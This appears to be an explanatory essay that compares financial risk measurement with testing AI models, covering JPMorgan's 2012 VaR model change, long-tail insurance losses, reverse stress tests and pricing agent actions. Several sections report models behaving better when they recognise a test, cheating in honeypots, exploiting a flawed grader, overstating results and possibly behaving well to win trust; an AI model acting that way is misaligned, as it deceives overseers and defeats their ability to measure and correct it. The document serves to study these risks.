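None of these experiments could measure how often training produces a rare harmful goal. If the goal appears in none of five training runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its frequency is still 45%. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 runs without the goal, and the tester would have to recognise the goal in any run that had it.

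### A trader who doesn't know which market model is right

Traders face a similar uncertainty, because several models of a market can fit the same prices, just as several strategies can fit the same trading record. Suppose a trader who sells crash insurance gives 95% weight to a model in which a crash has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year, and 5% weight to one in which the chance is 1 in 100. The combined probability is

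0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005,

or about 1 in 2,000. The model that the trader considers unlikely accounts for 98% of it. A trader who simply picked the more probable model would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 50.

Ten years without a crash would lower the weight on the pessimistic model only from 5% to 4.5%. The result would be the same after 10,000 clean tests of an agent whose harmful goal would show once in 100,000 tests, because the expected number of visible failures is only 0.1 in both cases.

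An AI developer can repeat at least part of the training to estimate how likely each outcome is. A trader has to guess these probabilities, because the last ten years can't be rerun to see how often they would have included a crash. But a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas the market doesn't change because one small trader is studying it.

A trader can also limit the damage without deciding which model is right, by selling only as much insurance as the firm could pay out after a crash. The equivalent for an agent is an automatic limit, like the one Knight lacked, that applies to all its copies combined.

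## JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss: when the tested party responds to the measure

Unlike a small trader, a large bank may change a market by estimating its risk. The bank's managers use the estimate to set limits, its traders look for positions that fit within those limits, and their trades can be big enough to move prices. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, lost at least $6.2 billion on a portfolio whose reported risk had fallen sharply a few weeks before the worst losses began. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the case from emails, recorded calls and internal risk reports in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

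### How the reported risk fell by half

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios, run from London, began as protection against companies defaulting. It held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. In late 2011 the bank's managers wanted the office to reduce its capital requirement. Closing the existing positions would have been expensive, so the traders kept many of them and sold protection on other groups of companies, intending the new positions to offset the old ones. The sales also brought in premiums, as selling puts did for Capital Decimation Partners. In three months the face value of the portfolio tripled from $51 billion to $157 billion, and rival traders nicknamed the man behind the trades "the London Whale".

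By mid-January 2012 the growing portfolio had pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit for one-day VaR at the 95% level. Managers raised the limit to $140 million for the rest of the month. Senior managers were told by email that a new VaR model would soon end the problem, and it did. When the office switched models at the end of January, its reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. The traders could now enlarge the portfolio without breaching the limit, although it was no safer than before.

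JPMorgan's explanation was that the old model overstated the risk. The bank's task force reported in 2013 that the new one ran on spreadsheets that an employee updated by copying and pasting. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of its old and new values instead of their average. For a rise from 100 to 110, it would give 10/210, or 4.8%, instead of 10/105, or 9.5%. This error halves the estimated volatility wherever the formula applies. In May 2012 the bank went back to the old model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

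Other measures had given warning. Between January and April the office exceeded its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times, and managers often responded by raising a limit or disputing the measure. Early in 2012, one measure estimated extreme losses over a full year at $6.3 billion, a figure the office's senior risk manager called "garbage". The match with the final loss is partly luck, because an estimate of an extreme loss is not a prediction that it will happen, but the traders had also not yet found a way to lower the estimate.

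The subcommittee also found that the traders had stopped valuing the portfolio near the midpoint of dealers' quoted prices and started using more favourable prices within the quoted range. By 16 March, the two methods gave valuations that differed by $432 million. This weakened any backtest, because the reported losses and the VaR were both too low. The gap between them became obvious on 10 April, when the portfolio lost more than $400 million, about six times the new model's average VaR.

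### Why market risk responds to being measured

*The Emperor has no Clothes* (Danielsson, 2001) had described the general problem a decade earlier by comparing a risk manager with a weather forecaster. Forecasting rain doesn't affect whether it rains, but forecasting market risk changes what traders do, which determines the risk. Danielsson calls such risk endogenous, meaning that it arises inside the system being measured.

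His main example is the crisis that followed Russia's default in 1998. Many banks had similar limits and used similar models fitted to several calm years. When the volatility of some assets rose from 16 to 40, many limits were breached at once, so the banks all sold risky assets at the same time and pushed prices down further. Such a limit would protect one bank acting alone, but it made the crisis worse because all the banks followed it.

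JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office held so much of some contracts that it could not sell them without moving the price against itself, and other firms that learned of the position could bet that it would have to sell. The portfolio's risk therefore depended on its size, an effect that past prices would not show.

Danielsson starts from Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical relationship breaks down when people use it for policy. He adds the corollary that a risk model breaks down when regulators use it. He is more favourable to the models that banks use for their own purposes. JPMorgan's case seems to weaken that distinction, because the limit that the portfolio breached in January was the bank's own.

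VaR is also imprecise enough to give a bank some choice over the figure it reports. *The myth of the riskometer* (Danielsson, 2009) describes a VaR forecast for IBM's shares, perhaps the easiest kind to make, that is accurate to about 30% either way, depending on the model and its assumptions. A bank that may choose any defensible model can therefore report considerably lower risk without making an error or lying.

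### Halving VaR with a few options

A trader can also change the portfolio to suit the model, without changing the model. Danielsson shows that a pair of options is enough to do this. In a version with invented numbers, a fund holds $100 million of shares that follow an index.

| Change in the index | Probability | Loss on the shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1% rise | 95% | −$1 million (a profit) |
| 5% fall | 3% | $5 million |
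| 10% fall | 1.5% | $10 million |
| 20% fall | 0.5% | $20 million |

Losses stay within $5 million in 98% of cases and within $10 million in 99.5%, so the 99% VaR is $10 million. The trader now buys puts on $100 million of the index with a strike 5% below today's level, and pays for them by selling puts on $300 million with a strike 10% below. If each set of puts is priced at its average payout, both premiums are $150,000.

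| Change in the index | Shares | Puts bought | Puts sold | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% rise | −$1 million | 0 | 0 | −$1 million |
| 5% fall | $5 million | 0 | 0 | $5 million |
| 10% fall | $10 million | −$5 million | 0 | $5 million |
| 20% fall | $20 million | −$15 million | $30 million | $35 million |

The 99% VaR has halved to $5 million, but the largest loss has risen from $20 million to $35 million. The average profit is still $550,000. The trader has shifted losses into the worst 1% of outcomes, whose size VaR does not measure.

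The trade can't lower expected shortfall, and in that sense Danielsson is right that such a measure would make this manipulation impossible. But a supervisor using the 97.5% level, as the Basel rules now do, would get no warning. Expected shortfall at that level is $11 million both before and after the trade, because the trade only rearranges losses within the worst 2.5% of cases and leaves their average unchanged. At the 99% level, expected shortfall rises from $15 million to $20 million, but a trader who knew that the supervisor used 99% could design a trade that hid its extra losses in even rarer cases.

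### How often models recognise a test

A language model's parameters don't change during a test, so an AI test has no exact equivalent of prices that move in response to a trade. A test can still affect a model's behaviour, either beforehand, when a developer uses the test to train or select the model, or while the test runs, if the model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. They distinguish awareness that the model states in its answer or reasoning from awareness that shows only in its internal activations.

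By late 2025, models' ability to recognise tests was already making some of developers' results unreliable. Willison (2025) quotes the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's tests tempted models to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for a financial crime. The company declined to publish the full results for this model because it had often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, so its behaviour in them might not represent what it would do in a real situation.

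Anthropic has since begun to look for unspoken recognition too. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports an analysis of that model's activations, which found that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural suite. For newer models, an investigator with access to the activations reviews each transcript, and a judging model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects the recognition to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the latest results. The table adds an earlier figure, from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that covers only recognition the model put into words.

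| Model | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Audit transcripts where the model voiced suspicion | about 13% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Transcripts where it internally considered a test possible | about 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | The same | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The same | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same | 43% |

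Only the last four rows are comparable with one another. Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, has the highest score of the four. But the scores depend on a judge's reading of another system's interpretation of the activations, so an error in either would affect them. cheema makes the more important complaint that Anthropic's report gives little indication of whether recognition that shapes a choice makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

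### What changes when the recognition does

An experiment can answer that question by making the model more likely to recognise the test and observing whether its behaviour changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this by adding one sentence that told the model its task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The task was a honeypot, in which the designers had planted an easy way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs with the sentence and 34% without it. The sentence made almost no difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 53% of runs with it and 57% without it.

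Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The model with the highest awareness score is therefore also the one whose cheating changes when it is told about a test. This is suggestive, but the experiment took a couple of days and covered one task. Its author calls it very tentative, and chose the sentence about the test because it had looked the most telling in earlier work.

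In the same post, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a whole benchmark of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But when peralice tried an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader that nobody had planted as bait, Fable 5.2 exploited the flaw. It also seemed to overstate its results about as often as Opus 5.5. The improvement may therefore be mostly in how Fable 5.2 handles recognisable traps. If so, its low cheating rate on honeypots makes it look more honest than it is elsewhere.

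Researchers can weaken a model's recognition that it is being tested by altering its activations during the test. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues altered a model's written reasoning instead. They had trained OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly, which reduced its covert actions in their tests from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model also mentioned being tested more often. When they altered those mentions, covert actions became more common if the reasoning no longer recognised the test and less common if it did, so part of the apparent improvement came from the model noticing the test.

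Not every model behaves very differently when it recognizes a test. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had "shown only modest behavioral effects" so far. A model can recognize a test and still act as it would in real use. Anthropic asks its models to do this in the document that sets out their intended character, but Fable 5.2 did not do so in that one honeypot.

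### Three explanations for better behaviour in tests

A model may behave better in tests because its training resembled them. If developers reward good conduct in thousands of artificial scenarios, the model learns to behave well in similar scenarios, whether or not it can detect that it is being tested.

Alternatively, the model might recognise the test and behave differently as a result, without aiming to look good. It might treat the scenario as a puzzle or fiction, or it might have learned that tasks described as benchmarks call for extra care. Recognising the test could also make a model behave worse, since its actions in an invented company cause no real harm.

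The model might also behave well so that people will trust or release it, while intending to act differently later. Such a model might try to evade other forms of oversight.

| Explanation | Effect of telling the model about the test | Where real use would differ most |
|---|---|---|
| Training fits the test | Little | Tasks unlike those in training |
| Recognition without intent | Better or worse conduct | Tasks that look less artificial |
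| Deliberate good behaviour | Better conduct | Tasks where misbehaving would gain the most |

Fable 5.1's results fit the first explanation, because it cheated about as often with the added sentence as without it. The results for Fable 5.2 and o3 need a further explanation, since the tasks stayed the same and only the recognition changed, but they don't establish intent. A sentence saying that a benchmark measures behaviour also hints that behaviour matters here, and a model could respond to it as it would to an instruction to be careful. *Section 4a*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, mentions occasional cases where the model reasoned internally about its grader. One would expect such reasoning after training in which graders decided the rewards, whether or not the model had a plan.

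So the evidence supports the view that some recent models behave better because they recognise a test, and that training that fits the test probably contributes. It doesn't show that released models behave well in ordinary tests as part of a plan to misbehave afterwards. To distinguish such a plan from mere recognition of the test, a tester could tell the model that it is in a test whose results nobody will use. A model that behaves well only to win trust would then have less reason to behave well, though it might not believe the tester.

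The subcommittee faced the same question of intent about JPMorgan, where an honest belief that the old model was too strict, a spreadsheet error and a wish to escape the limit could each have led to a lower reported VaR. Intent affected who deserved blame, but not how far the reported VaR was from the actual risk.

### Why more samples don't close the gap

Suppose a model recognises a share r of the runs in a test. It misbehaves at a rate a when it recognises the test and b when it doesn't. The tester measures

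r × a + (1 − r) × b.

If the model seldom mistakes real use for a test, the rate in deployment is close to b. With Fable 5.2's figures of 7% and 34%, a test that the model recognised 90% of the time would give 0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 34%, or 9.7%, less than a third of the rate when it doesn't recognise the test. The real gap may be wider, because the 34% probably includes runs in which the model suspected a test without being told. More runs would make the 9.7% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 34%.

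The effect is larger when testing finds no failures. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. If the model recognised 99% of the runs as tests and would never fail in those, only the other 30 are evidence about deployment, and the bound rises to about 10%. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to label records of standard tests, it identified about 99% correctly, though a model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the question unprompted.

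This calculation also assumes that the runs in which the agent doesn't recognise the test are a fair sample of the dangerous situations, which is probably false. A scenario in which an agent could steal a fortune or disable its own monitoring tends to look invented, so the runs it doesn't recognise as tests are likely to be the low-stakes ones. The tail of the measured distribution, which is the part a trader's test is meant to measure, is then less reliable than the mean.

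### Realistic inputs, internal states and real use

Realistic inputs address the cause of the problem, and replaying recorded conversations is the most developed way to get them. But in OpenAI's replay, GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being tested more often than its predecessor did, so testers may have to keep improving their simulations just to keep them equally convincing to newer models. Testers also lose the advantage of using real situations when they invent the high-stakes ones that the records lack.

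A tester can also accept that the model will sometimes detect a test, and measure how much this changes its behavior. This takes two versions of each task, one that plainly states it is a test and one that doesn't. About 50 runs of each version are enough to clearly show a gap like the one between 7% and 34%. Rare failures take many more runs, roughly 10,000 of each version to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000. Matching rates are reassuring only if the model did not detect that the unlabelled version was also a test.

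Examining a model's internal activations could tell the tester whether it recognised the test. Yalvaçer suggests in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic's use of this method may be the most innovative part of the system card. The method resembles looking at a bank's positions as well as its VaR, and a model can't avoid it merely by keeping its suspicions out of its reasoning. However, nobody fully understands what the activations mean. Suppressing the pattern that seems to stand for "this is a test" may also disturb the model's general judgement, which could itself cause any misbehaviour that follows. Testers can check for this by making changes of the same size in random directions and comparing the results. They should also be wary of training a model to have low awareness scores, since that would give the measure the same role as JPMorgan's VaR limit.

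Measurement after release uses real inputs, so realism is not in question. It is the best way to correct estimates of common, reversible failures such as overstated results, but it still relies on a monitor noticing the failure. Evidence from outside the planned tests can also change how a developer assesses larger risks. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of newly disclosed incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

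If a failure happens once and can't be undone, measurements after release will detect it only when the loss has occurred. JPMorgan's daily results eventually revealed the flaws in its VaR model, but by then the bank held $157 billion of contracts that it could not sell quickly. A developer can reduce this risk by releasing a model in stages, with small limits at first on what it can spend or delete. This works only if the model's failures appear while the limits are small. A model that behaves well until it controls something large would pass the early stages, and the developer would raise its limits because of those good results.

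## A fire insurer's unbounded claims: when the average loss cannot be estimated

Releasing a model in stages and fixing whatever goes wrong works well against common failures. AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that this approach can't remove a risk that comes mostly from rare, very large losses. His example in *What's Hard About Long Tails?* is a fire insurer with revenue of $2.5 million a month. Claims are low in most months, but they come to around $5 million about once a year and around $25 million about once every ten years. In general, claims of around $N million occur once every N^1.5 months.

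According to Wentworth, the insurer's expected profit in a random month is minus infinity because the mean claim is infinite, even though every individual claim is finite. Suppose the insurer investigates each big fire and prevents that kind from happening again. Fires of different sizes tend to have different causes, so preventing the once-a-year fires does little to prevent the once-a-century ones. After a few decades the insurer has eliminated 95% of its fires, but Wentworth says its expected profit is still minus infinity. Wentworth concludes that fixing problems as they come up cannot handle a long tail.

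### Checking the insurer's average claim

Let X be one month's claims in millions of dollars. Under a power law,

P(X > x) = x^(−α), for x ≥ 1.

A smaller tail exponent, α, means a heavier tail. The mean of X is the area under this curve:

mean = 1 + ∫ x^(−α) dx, with x running from 1 to infinity.

This equals α/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1, and is infinite if α is 1 or less.

If Wentworth's frequencies are the chances of reaching each claim size, α is 1.5 and the mean is finite, at $3 million a month. The insurer then loses half a million dollars a month on average. That loss is uncertain because Wentworth gives the frequencies only for large claims. Months with claims of $5 million or more contribute $1.34 million to the mean, so the insurer would make a profit if its claims in the other months averaged less than about $1.27 million.

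Wentworth is right that the mean is infinite only if the probability density falls as 1/x^k, with k between 1 and 2. But k is α + 1, which is 2.5 for this insurer, so the mean is finite. Wentworth seems to have used α, the exponent for the probability of exceeding a claim size, as the exponent of the density. For the mean to be infinite, claims of $N million or more would have to arrive at least once every N months, and the once-a-decade month would cost about $120 million.

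The table shows how much each range of monthly claims adds to the mean, in millions of dollars.

| Monthly claims | α = 1.5 | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $10 million | 2.05 | 2.30 | 2.2 |
| $10 million to $100 million | 0.65 | 2.30 | 6.8 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 0.21 | 2.30 | 21.6 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 0.06 | 2.30 | 68.4 |

With an exponent of 1.5, the additions shrink quickly and the total approaches 3. With an exponent of 1 or less, they never shrink, so the total grows without limit.

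### What survives of the argument

When the mean is finite, fixing common problems lowers the average loss a lot. If the insurer could prevent the claims in all but the worst 5% of months, its average claims would fall by 63%. But its chance of ruin might not change. Claims reach $100 million in one month in 1,000, so the chance of at least one such month in ten years is 11%, with or without the fixes. One such month would ruin an insurer with less than $100 million to pay claims.

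Wentworth adds that the fixes remove warnings, because the insurer no longer sees fires that are big but not disastrous. A commenter objects that small fires never gave any warning of disasters with unrelated causes. That is true, but moderate losses also help estimate the probability of extreme ones. For example, Anthropic forecasts rare failures by extrapolating from the riskiest queries in a test, and would have less useful data if the developer had already fixed the model's responses to those queries.

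Several other replies are based on the fact that real losses have a cap. An insurer can't pay more than the combined limits of its policies, even if its claims have followed a power law at every size seen so far. With a cap of $10 billion, the mean is finite for all three exponents, at $2.98 million, $10.2 million and $199 million a month. For the heaviest tail, however, doubling the cap raises the mean to $282 million. A cap guarantees that an average exists, but the average may depend mostly on the cap and on events nobody has observed. An operator can set a low cap for an agent, such as the automatic spending limit that Knight lacked.

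Wentworth accepts that losses usually have a limit, with human extinction as the main exception, and says the usual difficulty is the number of unrelated rare failures. In a driverless car with 100 subsystems, any six might interact badly. Wentworth puts the number of possible problems at 100⁶, or a trillion, but this counts each group of six many times in different orders. There are about 1.2 billion distinct groups, which is still far too many to fix one by one.

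Whether repeated fixing can still work depends on how many separate causes the failures have. Suppose an agent fails in one run in 1,000, and its developer permanently removes each cause the first time it appears. If there are ten causes, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing per run, the developer will almost certainly fix all ten within a million runs. If there are a million causes, each with a 1 in a billion chance, the developer will fix only about 1,000 of them in a million runs, and the failure rate will fall by about a thousandth of its value.

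Commenters disagree about which case is typical. One argues that a fairly safe car is more likely to fail by mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for one riding it than through an interaction of six subsystems. Another notes that large technology companies build valuable software by fixing bugs as they appear. Wentworth replies that those companies would not have survived if one bug in a hundred had killed somebody. For AI agents, the answer probably varies by failure. An agent may delete other people's files in thousands of different situations for the same reason, and one change in its training could then prevent all of those deletions.

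### How slowly an average settles

When the variance is finite, the typical error of a sample average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, n, so halving the error takes four times as much data. That rule fails when α is below 2, because the variance is infinite. For α between 1 and 2, the typical error shrinks in proportion to n^(−(1 − 1/α)), so halving it takes 8 times as much data if α is 1.5 and 2,048 times as much if α is 1.1.

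Most records also make the average look too low. A record of n months has about a 37% chance of containing no month as bad as the one-in-n level. The table gives the average claims to expect in a record with no such month, in millions of dollars. The first column is for an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail.

| Length of record | Thin tail, true mean 3 | α = 1.5, true mean 3 | α = 1.1, true mean 11 |
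|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.88 | 2.41 | 3.9 |
| 100 years | 2.98 | 2.72 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 years | 3.00 | 2.87 | 6.3 |

In other records, the average is too high. When α is 1.5, about 10% of ten-year records include a month with claims of at least $113 million, which alone adds at least $0.94 million to the monthly average. If α is 1 or less, there is no finite true average, and the recorded average tends to keep rising as the record gets longer.

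The insurer can't easily tell which case it is in. If the power law applies only to months with claims above $5 million, ten years of data contain about 11 of them. With k such months, the standard error of an estimated exponent α is roughly α/√k. For an estimate of 1.5, that is 0.45, so a 95% interval would run from about 0.6 to 2.4, which is too wide to show whether the mean loss is finite.

### When a bad possibility only has to exist

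If nobody can estimate the average, one response is to plan for the worst case. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thinks that people working on AI alignment often confuse several different reasons for doing so:

- An opponent may be looking for the weak point. If a misaligned AI proposes plans and ten clever people check them, it will probably find a harmful plan that they miss.
- Most of the available possibilities may be bad, so that even a random choice is likely to be bad.
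- A solution for the worst case also works in easier ones. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, whether or not anyone is listening.
- Extra work may make the most difference in situations that are worse than expected.
- There may be many separate ways to fail, such as a terrorist corrupting the training data, each unlikely but worth preventing.
- People's plans tend to be too optimistic.

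Shlegeris's most useful distinction for a tester is between an AI that might act against its developers and the training process that produced it. A misaligned AI would search for a way past its safeguards, so it matters whether one exists. The training process does not search for ways to cause harm, so if it could produce a dangerous model but very rarely does, what matters is how often that happens.

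Suppose a set of safeguards has 100 gaps and the developer closes 99 of them. The risk falls by 99% if failures strike at random, but hardly falls if the model can find the remaining gap. In the second case, the developer would do better to reduce the chance that training produces such a model. Reducing it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, for example, cuts the risk by 90% even with the gap open. Fire insurers face a similar difference between lightning, which strikes regardless of protection, and an arsonist who looks for the least protected building.

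According to one reply to Shlegeris, most worst-case assumptions make the technical problem impossible to solve, and solutions tested under realistic conditions may also work in conditions quite different from those tested.

### Stress tests that start from failure

Banks can study severe losses without first estimating their probability. In a stress test, a bank or its supervisor chooses a bad scenario and calculates the loss. For a reverse stress test, SAMA's *Reverse Stress Testing* (2011), a rule from Saudi Arabia's central bank, requires banks to specify an outcome that threatens their survival and work backward to the scenarios that could cause it. ICAEW's *what is reverse stress testing*, a guide from an accountants' institute, adds that such a test can consider combinations of adverse events, whereas a conventional one might change one factor at a time.

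Capital Decimation Partners, the imaginary fund that sold crash insurance, illustrates the difference between ordinary and reverse stress tests. An ordinary test might calculate how much the fund's first position would lose if the index fell by 20%, which is $10.52 million. A reverse test starts from the loss of the fund's entire $10 million and works back to what could cause it. Solving the same profit formula for the index level gives a fall of 19.4% by the expiry date. The tester would also look for anything that could ruin the fund sooner, such as a demand for more collateral.

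In 2026, the European Central Bank ran a reverse stress test on the banks it supervises. It told each bank to design a geopolitical scenario that would reduce its main capital ratio by three percentage points. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and €15 billion of this capital would need a scenario that cost it about €3 billion. In the EU-wide stress tests, by contrast, every bank faces the same scenario and the main result is the effect on capital.

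The ECB found that most banks had meaningfully translated their scenarios into specific risks. But a bank that starts from failure may still miss the right cause. *Crisis?* (Pielichata, 2026) reports that some banks focused mainly on tariffs. The method also doesn't put a price on the risk. *The ECB's geopolitical stress test needs a price* (Grünbichler, 2026) argues that what insurance against such losses should cost could only be learned from a market, and that no such market exists.

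An AI developer could start from the permanent loss of a customer's database and work out what would allow an agent to cause it. The agent would need permission to delete the database, the backups would have to be missing or within the agent's reach, and the deletion would have to finish before any person or program could stop it. Changing any one of these conditions blocks that route to the loss, whatever the agent's goal and however likely it was to try.

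In red teaming, people or other models deliberately attack a system to make it misbehave. They usually start with the system and look for any serious failure they can cause. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but the success rate doesn't show how likely failure is in ordinary use. That proof may be all the developer needs if an opponent would search for the same weakness, but if failures arise by accident, the developer also needs to know how common the triggering inputs are.

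### Pricing disasters that have not happened

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out that red teams, too, can test only for hazards that somebody has anticipated. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how often each might happen and what it would cost. The organisers would publish each scenario with its estimates, then start on a new one.

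The calculation multiplies the estimated frequency, λ, by the average loss, ξ. If underwriters estimate that a scenario has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $50 billion, it adds $50 million a year to the expected loss. If an analyst has probability π of thinking of the scenario, their estimate of the expected annual loss will be too low by (1 − π)λξ on average, which is $40 million if π is 0.2.

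The model for this is a US terrorism insurance programme in which insurers estimate their losses from invented attacks. In one, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and the instructions specify the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind. Insurers can use their records of the buildings and workers they cover in that area to estimate the size of the loss, which is the main purpose of the exercise. They have no such records for estimating its probability, which is much harder.

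Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who doesn't speculate will underestimate the risk. They measure the shortfall against the speculators' estimate, so the result depends on the model's assumption that the underwriters are right on average. The model also assumes a finite average loss, and its formulas for uncertainty hold only if the variance is finite. A power law with an exponent of 1.5 has an infinite variance, so the formulas don't apply even to the milder version of Wentworth's insurer.

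The proposal is still useful in practice. Separating the writers from the underwriters lets the underwriters assign a very low probability to a vivid but implausible story, and a detailed scenario may reveal a step at which somebody could prevent the disaster. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that a misaligned AI might choose harmful actions that no scenario had covered, so they suggest keeping some scenarios private. They have not yet tried the process on AI risks.

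### Pricing an agent's actions

In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) start with recorded behaviour. They price each combination of customer, task and trace of the agent's actions, because the same command can be harmless in a test database and ruinous in a live one. Fixed rules give each action a risk score r. Actions that only read information score zero. The score for other actions rises with how hard they are to reverse, how much they affect, how uncertain the agent is, when they occur and how clearly one could tell from the logs that the agent caused the loss.

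The risk of the whole trace is

R = 0.6 × (mean score) + 0.4 × (average of the worst 20% of scores),

so the second part is an expected shortfall over the actions in one run. The estimated probability of failure is 1/(1 + e^(3 − 6R)).

In Xu and colleagues' worked example, an agent corrects how a program reads dates and then converts a live database to a new format. Eight of its ten actions score zero, the correction scores 0.081 and the conversion 0.621. They calculate a 22% chance of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453, and the premium, which includes a charge for tail risk, is $12,324. The second part of their formula should average the worst 20% of scores, which is two of the ten, but they use only the worst one. Averaging the two lowers the chance of failure to 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800.

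Getting the sum right doesn't make the price reliable, because most of the financial inputs are assumptions:

| Input | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's actions | 1,000 recorded runs of coding agents | Data |
| Types of loss | 10,037 public cybersecurity incidents | Data, but not about agents |
| Rough scale of losses | 31 public cases, from small chatbot disputes to a $2.3 billion cyberattack | Data, but selected and mostly not about agents |
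| Value at risk for each customer | Four invented customer types, averaging $2,000 to $250,000 | Assumption |
| Failure rates in the simulated portfolio | 7% to 15%, depending on the task, guided by benchmarks | Assumption |
| Size of a loss after a failure | A chosen distribution for each type of task | Assumption |
| Loss prevented by human review | A chosen value | Assumption |

The calculation doesn't include insurance claims for losses caused by agents, because no systematic record of them exists yet. Two reviewers checked the labels on 300 traces, and the second accepted 295 of the suggested labels unchanged. Xu and colleagues say this result supports the labelling rules but doesn't confirm the dollar amounts.

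The choice of distribution matters most for the largest losses. For financial tasks, Xu and colleagues use a lognormal distribution with a mean of $501,000 per failure. They cite Knight's loss of about $460 million as a guide to the upper tail, but under their distribution only about one failure in 17 million would cost that much. Under a power law with the same mean and an exponent of 1.5, about one in 145,000 would. An insurer could need a very long time to collect enough claims to tell which distribution is closer to the truth.

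The headline result comes from a simulated portfolio, where pricing by trace reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. However, the program generated each trace's risk scores from the same hidden failure probability that the pricing was supposed to estimate. On 5,000 real coding runs, a failed run had a higher risk score than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores therefore contain some information about failure, but far less than in the simulation.

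Xu and colleagues also found that more accurate prices did not keep the insurer solvent. Even with the largest charge for tail risk they report, premiums covered claims and running costs in only 79.8% of simulated periods. The insurer in this test had no capital or reinsurance, and the higher premiums drove customers away.

Failures shared by many customers are even harder to insure. Adding customers makes the event larger without making it rarer, as with any trigger that many copies share. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend limits on cover, reinsurance or government support.

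They restrict the method to agents with a defined role, limited permissions and a history of comparable runs. An agent that explores freely or sets itself new goals has no such history, so they advise against ordinary insurance for it until someone narrows its role or caps its losses.
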